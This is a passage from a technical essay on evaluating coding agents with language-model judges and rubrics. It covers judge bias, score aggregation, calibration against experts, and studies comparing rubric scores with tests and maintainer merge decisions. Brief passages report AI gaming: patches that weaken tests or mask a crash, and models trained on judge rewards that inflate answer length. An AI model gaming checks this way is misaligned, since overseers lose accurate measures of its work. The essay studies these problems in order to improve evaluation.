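*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite bias, with judge models stricter than human experts. For each of 100 research goals, three machine-learning experts checked two plans against a list of yes/no criteria. One plan came from a language model trained to write research plans, and the other from the same model before that training. When most experts said a plan failed a criterion, the judge models agreed 89% to 98% of the time, but they agreed only 22% to 49% of the time when most experts said it passed.

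The experts and the judge models seem to have applied different standards. The experts generally passed a criterion if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. The study's instructions told judge models to pass a criterion only if the relevant part of the plan had none of seven defects, including vagueness, weak justification and unnecessary cost. A single defect could therefore lead a judge model to fail a criterion that an expert had passed.

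A majority vote of the three judge models was just as strict, passing only 32% to 35% of the criteria that the experts passed. The published rates imply that the experts passed about 84% of the criteria for the trained model's plans and 78% for the original model's, while the judge models' majority passed about 30% and 25%. Both put the trained model ahead by a similar margin. A bias that affects two agents about equally can preserve the comparison between them, even when their scores are far too low.

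Instructions can change whether a judge model is too lenient or too strict. Goel and colleagues found that the smaller models they could run themselves were often too lenient, and that asking for a list of weaknesses before the verdict made them stricter. On a 0-to-2 scale, a judge model that checks only whether a feature exists will give a 2 to much of the work that deserves a 1, while one that treats any fault as a failure will give that work a 0.

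### When the numbers affect the score

A judge model may also favour a particular number regardless of what it stands for. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested this by reversing the numbers in a rubric without changing the descriptions, so that "excellent" became 1 instead of 5. They then converted the scores back:

**converted score = lowest score + highest score − score given**

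If the judge model follows the descriptions, the converted scores should match the original ones. Some would differ anyway because a judge model's scores can vary between runs, so Kim and colleagues also ran the original rubric twice. They measured how much lower agreement was after reversal than between the two runs with the original rubric.

The test covered seven judge models and five benchmarks of summaries, chatbot answers and similar text, for a total of 35 model-benchmark pairs. Reversing the rubric's numbers lowered agreement in 34 pairs, and by more than two percentage points in 30. On news summaries, Gemma 4 31B repeated 97.7% of its scores when the rubric stayed the same but only 80.8% when the numbers were reversed. GPT-5.4 repeated fewer scores under the same rubric (86.2%), but its rate fell by only about four percentage points after the reversal.

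One remedy is to score each item in both directions and average the two scores. This improved agreement with human ratings over a single ordinary run in 13 of 14 cases, but the rank correlations rose by at most 0.04. Part of the gain may come from the averaging alone.

The study used only five-point and ten-point scales. On a reversed 0-to-2 scale, each score is converted by subtracting it from 2. A judge model that writes 2 regardless of quality would therefore produce a 2 in one direction and a converted 0 in the other, which would reveal the error. A judge model that mistakes flawed work for excellent work would give it the top level in both directions, so reversing the scale would not correct ordinary leniency. Reversal would also fail to detect a judge model that always writes 1, because 1 converts to 1.

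### Combining several scores

The choice of how to combine scores matters most when raters disagree. The table shows four formulas for three raters.

| Grades | Mean | Rounded mean | Majority | Most severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.67 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | None | 0 |
| 2, 2, 2, but experts give 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The mean keeps the most information, so it suits totals and rankings. A majority vote is safer than a rounded mean for gates, but it gives no result when all three grades differ. The median, or middle grade, equals the majority grade when there is one and is 1 when the grades are 2, 1 and 0.

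None of these formulas corrects the last row. An expert adjudicator could, but many teams send the adjudicator only disagreements. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI had reviewers escalate low-confidence cases as well as disagreements. A random sample of unanimous scores should also go to the adjudicator, since raters may be confident in an error they share.

Keeping the most severe of several raters' grades makes sense when missing a fault is much worse than a false alarm. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how OpenAI used this rule to select benchmark tasks. The company recruited 93 software developers to check 1,699 tasks for unclear descriptions and for tests that might reject valid solutions. Three developers rated the severity of both problems in each task from 0 to 3, and OpenAI discarded any task that even one of them rated 2 or 3 for either problem. Together with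 a check for other major problems, this removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI acknowledged that the rule probably removed some sound tasks.

If three raters each wrongly flag a sound task 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the most-severe rule rejects 27% of sound tasks, compared with 3% for a majority vote. If each rater independently misses a real flaw 30% of the time, the most-severe rule misses 3% of flawed tasks, compared with 22% for a majority vote. Rejecting more sound tasks to catch more flawed ones can be worthwhile when there are plenty of tasks to choose from. The most-severe rule is a poor way to score agents, because each additional rater can lower the score but never raise it.

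Even this cautious rule missed many flaws. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark in February 2026, partly because models had seen some of the solutions in training. It had also audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks that the original three developers had all accepted. Some flaws are hard to spot by reading. One set of tests required a function name that the task never mentioned, which is much easier to notice after a valid solution has failed.

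### Mixed panels and fresh evidence

A panel of different judge models can cancel out opposite biases, but not biases the models share. The three judge models in Goel and colleagues' study were all too strict, so their combined vote was also too strict. Kohli's nine models had the same problem, and together they were worth about two independent votes.

Weak members can also make a panel worse. Rao and Callison-Burch combined Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-5.4 nano and the much older Llama 3.1 8B. The panel's majority vote matched the reference in 57.1% of cases, while Gemini alone matched it in 60.4%. A majority vote over five Gemini runs increased Gemini's agreement only to 61.5%.

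Trace2Eval gathers new evidence in each run, which addresses a different error. If three runs are based on the same recording of someone using a program, all of them will miss a broken page that the recording doesn't show, whereas exploring the program separately in each run gives three chances to find it. No study covered here compares the two methods, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

The benefit also depends on how the evaluator combines the runs. If each run independently has a 60% chance of finding the broken page, at least one of three runs will find it 94% of the time, but a majority will find it only 65% of the time, hardly better than a single run. A majority vote can discard a reproducible fault because two runs never opened the page, so it is better to pool the evidence, confirm the fault by repeating the steps that revealed it, and then grade the artifact.

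### Dropping disputed criteria

Another approach is to remove criteria on which judge models disagree. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, give each criterion a score based on how often all the judge models reach the same verdict:

**measurability = (1 + number of unanimous cases) ÷ (2 + total number of cases)**

With a threshold of 0.80, the method keeps a criterion with 9 unanimous cases out of 10 (10 ÷ 12 = 0.83) and drops one with 8 out of 10 (9 ÷ 12 = 0.75). It needs at least three judge models and no human scores.

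On legal tasks, this filter raised kappa between the judge models' majority verdict and human verdicts from 0.604 to 0.743. Some of that gain may come from leaving out the criteria that were hardest to judge. On two sets of financial tasks, the same threshold removed more than half of the criteria. A team that used it for software might lose a criterion about error recovery because recovery is hard to test.

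The filter also can't detect a bias that the judge models share. If they all give a 2 where experts give a 1, they agree perfectly, so the criterion gets the highest possible measurability. On the legal tasks, the judge models passed 55.6% to 62.9% of cases while people passed 47.1%, and filtering did not fully remove that gap. It therefore seems safer to use disagreement to find unclear wording, as Han and Kim suggest, than to delete criteria automatically.

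### Does a stronger judge model help?

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found almost no benefit from using stronger judge models to grade exams. Six inexpensive configurations of two models answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams, then graded all the answers three times. Differences between answers accounted for 95.6% of the variance in scores, and differences in how high the judges scored overall accounted for 0.2%. More expensive judges gave nearly the same scores as cheaper ones, and the two most expensive configurations agreed with each other slightly less than the two cheapest did.

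Lin then removed parts of the marking guidance for 12 questions. Removing the criteria and levels but keeping any official answer made no measurable difference (an intraclass correlation of 0.888, compared with 0.880). Removing the official answer as well lowered the correlation to 0.628 and raised scores by 7.4% of full marks. With both removed, the judge models came closer to their original scores when they reasoned more before grading. A strong judge model therefore matters more when it has to work out for itself what a good answer looks like.

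Software agents often work on tasks that have no official answer. To grade a new dashboard, for example, a judge model may need to run the program and look for faults, whereas Lin's judge models had all the evidence in front of them. No human marker graded the exams, so the study shows that cheap and expensive models agree, not that either is accurate.

Other results suggest that a stronger judge model avoids some errors but not others. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest judge model in Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison, matched the reference only 19.4% of the time, so a judge model can be too weak. But in Kim and colleagues' study, the larger of two Qwen3.5 models was more sensitive to reversed numbers than the smaller on four of five benchmarks. In Goel and colleagues' study, GPT-5 agreed most with experts about which of two plans was better, yet accepted the smallest share of the criteria that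 experts had passed.

### Checking a human-scored sample

The most dependable way to find a lean is to compare the judge model with experts on a sample of the work it will score. The simplest correction shifts the judge model's average by the gap found in the sample:

**corrected average = judge average on all tasks + (expert average − judge average on the sample)**

Suppose a judge model gives an agent an average of 1.70 for robustness across 129 tasks. On a random sample of 30 tasks, the judge model averages 1.72 and experts average 1.45, a gap of 0.27. The corrected average is 1.70 − 0.27 = 1.43. If the gaps on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 0.5, the correction has a margin of error of about 0.18, or 9% of the scale. That margin is small enough to detect strong leniency but too large to separate two agents with close scores. Each agent needs its own sample, because a judge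 model can be more lenient with one than with another.

A team can also use experts' scores to screen judges before they start scoring. Before the 2024 project began, OpenAI's engineers carefully labelled 50 tasks and used them to test and train the developers who applied to be annotators. A team could test a new judge model or revised instructions in the same way. It should set aside some of the expert-scored artifacts during revision and use them only for the final test.

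Correcting the average does not fix individual scores. If a judge model gives every artifact a 2, checking a sample may show that 40% of those scores should be 1s, but not which of the unchecked scores are wrong. To fix individual scores, the team has to improve the anchors or the evidence until the judge model can distinguish 1s from 2s, or have people score that dimension.

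## Do the total scores track expert judgement?

A judge model could match an expert's score on every dimension and still produce totals that the expert would reject. In the CSV example, P and Q both total 8, but an expert might agree with all ten scores and still strongly prefer Q.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Evaluators who publish rubric scores may be making any of three claims.

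| Claim | What to compare | Suitable statistic |
|---|---|---|
| The judge model scores each dimension as an expert would | The 0, 1 or 2 that each gives the same artifact | Kappa for each dimension |
| The total orders artifacts as an expert would | Artifacts made for the same task | Share of pairs in the same order |
| The average orders agents as experts would | Agents' averages over many tasks | Rank correlation across agents |

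Agreement on each dimension doesn't show that the total scores rank artifacts correctly, because the ranking also depends on the weights, the gates and what the rubric leaves out. If no dimension covers security, the total won't distinguish a program that encrypts passwords from one that stores them as plain text, even with perfect agreement on every dimension.

A rubric that orders artifacts correctly can still put the agents in the wrong order. This invented example compares an expert's ratings with rubric scores for two agents' work on three tasks.

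| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's value for agent X | 60 | 60 | 20 | 47 |
| Expert's value for agent Y | 50 | 50 | 90 | 63 |
| Rubric total for agent X | 90 | 90 | 60 | 80 |
| Rubric total for agent Y | 50 | 50 | 70 | 57 |

The rubric scores the better artifact higher on every task, but it overstates X's two small leads and understates Y's large one, so its averages wrongly rank X above Y.

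As with Apgar scores, averages can be accurate even when individual totals are unreliable. Suppose one agent is truly 5 points better than another on every task, but scoring errors give the difference between their totals a standard deviation of 30 points. The better agent then scores higher on only 57% of tasks, but its average over 129 tasks is higher 97% of the time.

If the expert only accepts or rejects each artifact, the share of correctly ordered pairs is called AUROC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted artifact scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect order gives 1.

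### Choosing the best of 16 patches

The most detailed evidence on ordering coding work comes from weighted yes/no criteria, with tests as the reference instead of experts. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, used rubrics to choose among patches, or code changes, that a model had written for the same issue. Their method has three steps:

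1. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the project's files for up to 30 turns and writes the criteria. It has no access to the hidden tests, the accepted solution or the project's history.
2. The agent gives each criterion a weight of 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (must have). The criteria cover whether the edits stay within what the fix needs, whether the patch does what the issue asks, whether it avoids tricks such as weakening tests, and whether the code should run correctly.
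3. GPT-5 reads the issue and the patch, without running anything, and marks each criterion as met or not met. The score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight.

A patch that meets criteria weighted 3, 3 and 1 but misses one weighted 2 scores 7 ÷ 9 = 0.78.

Two models, both old now, wrote 16 patches each for each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The table shows how often each method's chosen patch passed the tests.

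| Selection method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Patch most similar to the other 15 | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to an agent's own solution | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| Judge model's overall verdict | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Agentic Rubrics | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubrics beat the best alternative by 3.5 and 4.0 points. They achieved 63% and 56% of the possible improvement from random to perfect choice, compared with 50% and 41% for the overall verdict. With 500 problems, each result has a standard error of about two points, so the lead is probably real but its size is uncertain.

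Part of the lead came from Sonnet reading the project's files. When it wrote its criteria from the issue alone, the pass rates fell by 4.0 and 1.4 points, to about 36.6% and 52.8%. The first is slightly below the overall verdict and the second is above it. Splitting a verdict into criteria may therefore help less than giving more information to whoever writes the criteria. For one issue, Sonnet named the class and the file when it could read the project, but otherwise asked for a change to whichever file generated the HTML for keyboard keys.

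The rubric scores also separated passing patches from failing ones, with an AUROC of 0.886 for patches by Qwen3-32B. This figure appears to pool patches from all the problems. Pooling can raise AUROC even if the scores don't distinguish good from bad patches for any one problem, because patches for easy problems tend both to score well and to pass.

Some patches passed the tests but scored below 0.7. In a sample of 100 problems, 54% of these low scores came from useful objections, and the other 46% came from criteria that were redundant, too prescriptive or in conflict with the task. One useful objection was to a patch that hid a fault without fixing its cause. Matplotlib, a plotting library, crashed because part of the program never received the object that draws the figure. The patch stopped the crash by returning a box of size zero whenever that object was missing.

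These percentages are weak evidence of how many valid faults the tests missed. GPT-5 both applied the rubrics and decided which objections were useful, and no developer checked those decisions.

### A larger comparison with tests

*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* adapts this method to estimate what share of a task's requirements a patch meets, giving more weight to important requirements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes the criteria and is told to include only requirements that any correct solution could meet. It aims for about eight criteria plus one for every 12 changed lines in the accepted solution, up to 60. GPT-5.4 then applies them without seeing the weights or the rest of the project.

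The study covers 7,291 patches that fifteen systems submitted for the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. About half passed the tests. On 400 tasks, at least one patch passed and at least one failed, which made it possible to check whether the passing patches scored higher.

The average AUROC within a task was 0.826, with a 95% interval from 0.805 to 0.847. Every passing patch scored higher than every failing one on 27% of the tasks, and the ranking was no better than chance on 9%. The researchers had tuned the criteria-writing instructions on 85 of the 500 tasks, using test results, but AUROC was slightly higher (0.838) on the remaining tasks. Passing patches scored 0.836 on average and failing patches 0.513, but 17.9% of the failing patches scored at least as high as the average passing one.

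Three cases show how a score and a test can disagree:

- **The test was too narrow.** A date field in Django crashed when a user entered a year that was out of range. Nine patches caught the error, returned the text that Django already used for other bad dates, and scored 1.0. All nine failed because the test demanded the text "0-0-0", which the issue never mentioned.
- **The test missed a fault.** Another Django patch removed an unwanted effect of default sorting but also broke sorting that a programmer had requested explicitly. It passed the tests and scored 0.083. The judge model correctly marked the broken sorting, although most of the lost credit came from other criteria, some of which were unfair.
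- **The judge model missed a fault.** A patch for Astropy, an astronomy library, contained a malformed line that prevented the code from loading. It scored 0.943.

The judge model also scored inconsistently. Four patches for one issue made the same effective change and nothing else, but it gave three of them 0.76 and the other 0.24.

Scores varied more with the choice of criteria than with the judge model's inconsistency. The standard deviation was 0.020 when the judge model scored a patch five times with the same rubric, and 0.081 when the agent wrote three new rubrics for the same task. Projects' own accepted solutions averaged only 0.814, and 9.4% of them scored below 0.5. Some of those solutions may have had real defects, but the criteria or the judge model's verdicts must also be suspect. A fixed set of dimensions, like Trace2Eval's, avoids the variation between rubrics, but any dimension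 it omits goes unscored on every task.

### Does the average order the agents?

The same study ranked the fifteen systems by the average score of their failing patches. An average over all patches would largely repeat the pass rate, because passing patches score higher. The ranking had a correlation of 0.968 with the ranking by pass rate. On the 42 tasks that every system failed, the correlation was still 0.914.

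One explanation is that better systems come closer to a solution when they fail. Another is that they write cleaner code, which a judge model may reward even when the code is no closer to working. The rankings agreed just as closely when the study used only patches that fail every test of the requested change, and for those patches tests can't show which explanation is right.

The gap in score between a system's average passing patch and its average failing patch was 0.480 for the weakest system but only 0.062 for the strongest, so the score is a weak guide to whether a given patch from the strongest system works. Some of that system's failing patches may be near misses or good solutions that a faulty test rejected, although about 70% of them passed none of the tests for the requested change. If the pattern holds for newer agents, rubric scores assigned without running the code will be least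 informative about the agents that people most want to compare.

The ranking of agents can also depend on the rubric and the tasks. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter criteria, and compared the scores of six models on the old and new versions.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
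| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

SWE-2 fell from third place to last, while the other five kept their relative order. The rank correlation between the two versions is 0.66. Because the tasks and criteria changed together, the comparison can't show which change caused SWE-2's drop, or which version is closer to expert judgement.

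### Would maintainers merge the code?

A maintainer's decision is closer to an expert verdict than a test result is. METR (2026), which found roughly half of test-passing changes unfit to merge, recruited four maintainers from the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The maintainers reviewed patches by five models for 95 SWE-bench Verified issues, on the site where they normally review code. They could not run the project's usual automated checks, but they knew that the patches had passed tests. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and rated its progress towards being mergeable from 0 to 100%.

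Across the five models, the test pass rate averaged 24.2 percentage points higher than the merge rate (standard error 2.7), after correcting for maintainers accepting only 68% of the human-written changes. Without the correction, the gap was 34.9 points. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ for current agents.

The correction is uncertain because it is based on only 47 human-written changes. A 95% interval for the 68% figure runs from about 54% to 80%, so a corrected score of 50% could be anywhere from about 43% to 63%. METR's published intervals do not include this uncertainty.

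Maintainers appear to have been more consistent when rating how complete a change was than when deciding whether to merge it. They rated the human-written changes 90% complete on average, and rated about 85% of them at least 80% complete, but would have merged only 68%. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about small final corrections. A validation study that only asks experts to accept or reject changes would make a good rubric look worse than it is.

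Merge rates also seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than test pass rates, but this estimate is much less certain than the gap, with a standard error of 5.5. The difference shrank to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1) when METR used only models that had been the best at their release.

Where tests and experts disagreed, the tests had mostly passed patches that the experts rejected. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. On these issues, a test result was good evidence of an expert's verdict only when the patch failed. A rubric is therefore most useful if it can rank the patches that pass. Neither rubric study checked this, because tests give all those patches the same result.

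### Choosing a yardstick

Tests miss qualities such as readability and, as the audit of SWE-Bench Pro showed, sometimes require the wrong thing. Maintainers notice more, but they disagree with each other and can miss faults that appear later. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 merged changes by coding agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects over the same period. The agents' changes had 1.62 times the odds of needing a later fix. If 10% of the human changes needed one, about 15% of the agents' changes would. This shows that merged code is not always finished, but it doesn't prove that the agents' code was worse, because they may have worked on different kinds of task.

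A reference score from the same rubric is the weakest check on a total score. Trace2Eval's adjudicator used the same eleven dimensions as the judge model, so agreement between them tests only whether the model applies the rubric as a person would. It can't show that the rubric lacks an important dimension or has a wrong weight.

FrontierCode reduces this problem by having each project's maintainers write the criteria, but does not remove it. To calibrate a rubric, its author writes four solutions intended to earn different scores between 0 and 100%. If the scores come out as intended, the rubric reflects its author's views, which another maintainer may not share. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer misclassifications than other leading benchmarks, based on Cognition's own analysis of agent trajectories. They report no comparison between the rubric scores and the decisions of maintainers who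 had not seen the rubric.

For some work, an expert's score is the only reference. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR report from November, included tasks that depend on judgement. On one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Because the experts considered all the work useless, this sample can't be used to test whether a rubric ranks better work higher. On another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, which is a reason for caution about using models as judges where good work is hard to define.

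### Training agents on rubric scores

A total score that ranks existing work well may become less accurate when developers train an agent to raise it. Training rewards any output that scores higher, including output the judge model scores too high by mistake. An evaluator might tolerate an occasional score of 0.943 for code that doesn't load, but training on that score wouldn't teach an agent to avoid such code.

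Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, studied this kind of training in medicine and science, not coding. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with the same rubrics but five different judge models. For science, they then measured accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions with an answer key that is independent of any rubric. Accuracy ranged from 34.5% to 40.6% depending on the judge used in training, so the choice of judge changed what the trained model could do as well as the scores it received.

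The medical evaluation used HealthBench, which is itself graded with rubrics. The table shows results on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, with answers cut off at about 1,000 tokens (word fragments).

| Judge model used in training | HealthBench score | Average length in characters | Answers of 4,000 characters or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.266 | 1,610 | 4.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.208 | 4,742 | 97.0% |
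| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.317 | 4,260 | 76.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.296 | 3,869 | 42.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with a penalty for length | 0.314 | 1,815 | 0.2% |

Training with gpt-oss-120b as judge produced a model that wrote very long answers and scored below the untrained one. The limit on answer length probably explains much of that drop, because all five trained models beat the untrained one when the limit was eight times higher. But the long answers would still be a problem for a user who wants a short one. Penalising length during training kept answers short without lowering the score.

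Liu and colleagues also combined two judge models, and in their best versions ignored answers on which the two disagreed strongly. This raised the HealthBench score from 0.339 with the best single judge to 0.364, but accuracy on GPQA Diamond only from 40.6% to 41.2%. The larger gain on HealthBench, which is graded with rubrics, could have other causes, since the two benchmarks cover different subjects. It is still a good reason to measure a trained agent with something other than the kind of rubric used to train it.

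Showing an agent its rubric results as feedback creates a milder version of the same risk. In Trace2Eval, for example, one rubric produced both the feedback and the final scores. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics* mentions preliminary trials that used tests as an independent measure. Agents that were shown the criteria their patches had failed solved more issues in some projects and about as many as before in others. Feedback can therefore lead to real repairs, but the paper gives no figures for how often.

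### The study that is missing

No published study appears to have validated a 0-to-2 total for coding agents against independent expert verdicts. Trace2Eval uses a 0-to-2 scale, but its reference scores come from its own rubric. The two studies of patches use yes/no criteria and compare the resulting scores with test results. METR's comparison uses independent experts but no rubric.

A suitable study would start with recent private tasks, so that neither the agents nor the judge model could have seen the solutions in training. Several agents would attempt each task, and the researchers would fix the anchors, weights and gates before anyone scored the results. Two groups would then work separately:

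- **Experts without the rubric.** At least two people who know the project would use each program, read its code and rank the artifacts by how close each is to something they would accept. They would not know which agent had made which artifact.
- **Raters with the rubric.** Other experts and the judge model would each score every dimension 0, 1 or 2.

Comparing the judge model's scores with those of the experts who used the rubric would test the dimension scores. Comparing each set of totals with the independent rankings would test the order of artifacts, and comparing the averages would test the order of agents. If the human raters' totals matched the rankings but the judge model's did not, the rubric would be sound and the judge model would need improvement. If neither matched, the dimensions or the weights would be the more likely problem. The study should also check whether a plain sum,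 the tests or a single overall verdict predicts the rankings just as well, since a rubric that adds nothing to these is not worth the effort.

Disagreement between experts limits how closely any total score can match their judgement. Suppose two experts order 80% of pairs the same way. If they are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, each orders about 89% of pairs correctly, so even a perfect total would agree with either expert only that often.

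Estimating the share of correctly ordered pairs to within five percentage points would take roughly 300 independent pairs if the true share is about 75%. The ranking of agents is harder to test because each agent counts as only one data point, however many tasks it attempts. With ten agents and a rank correlation of 0.8, the 95% interval would run from about 0.3 to 0.95.

An easier first step would be to score the patches that METR's maintainers reviewed on a 0-to-2 rubric and see whether the accepted ones get higher totals. Nearly all of those patches passed their tests, so the result would show whether a rubric adds information that tests lack. The comparison would cover only small changes to three Python projects, and most patches would have only one maintainer's opinion.
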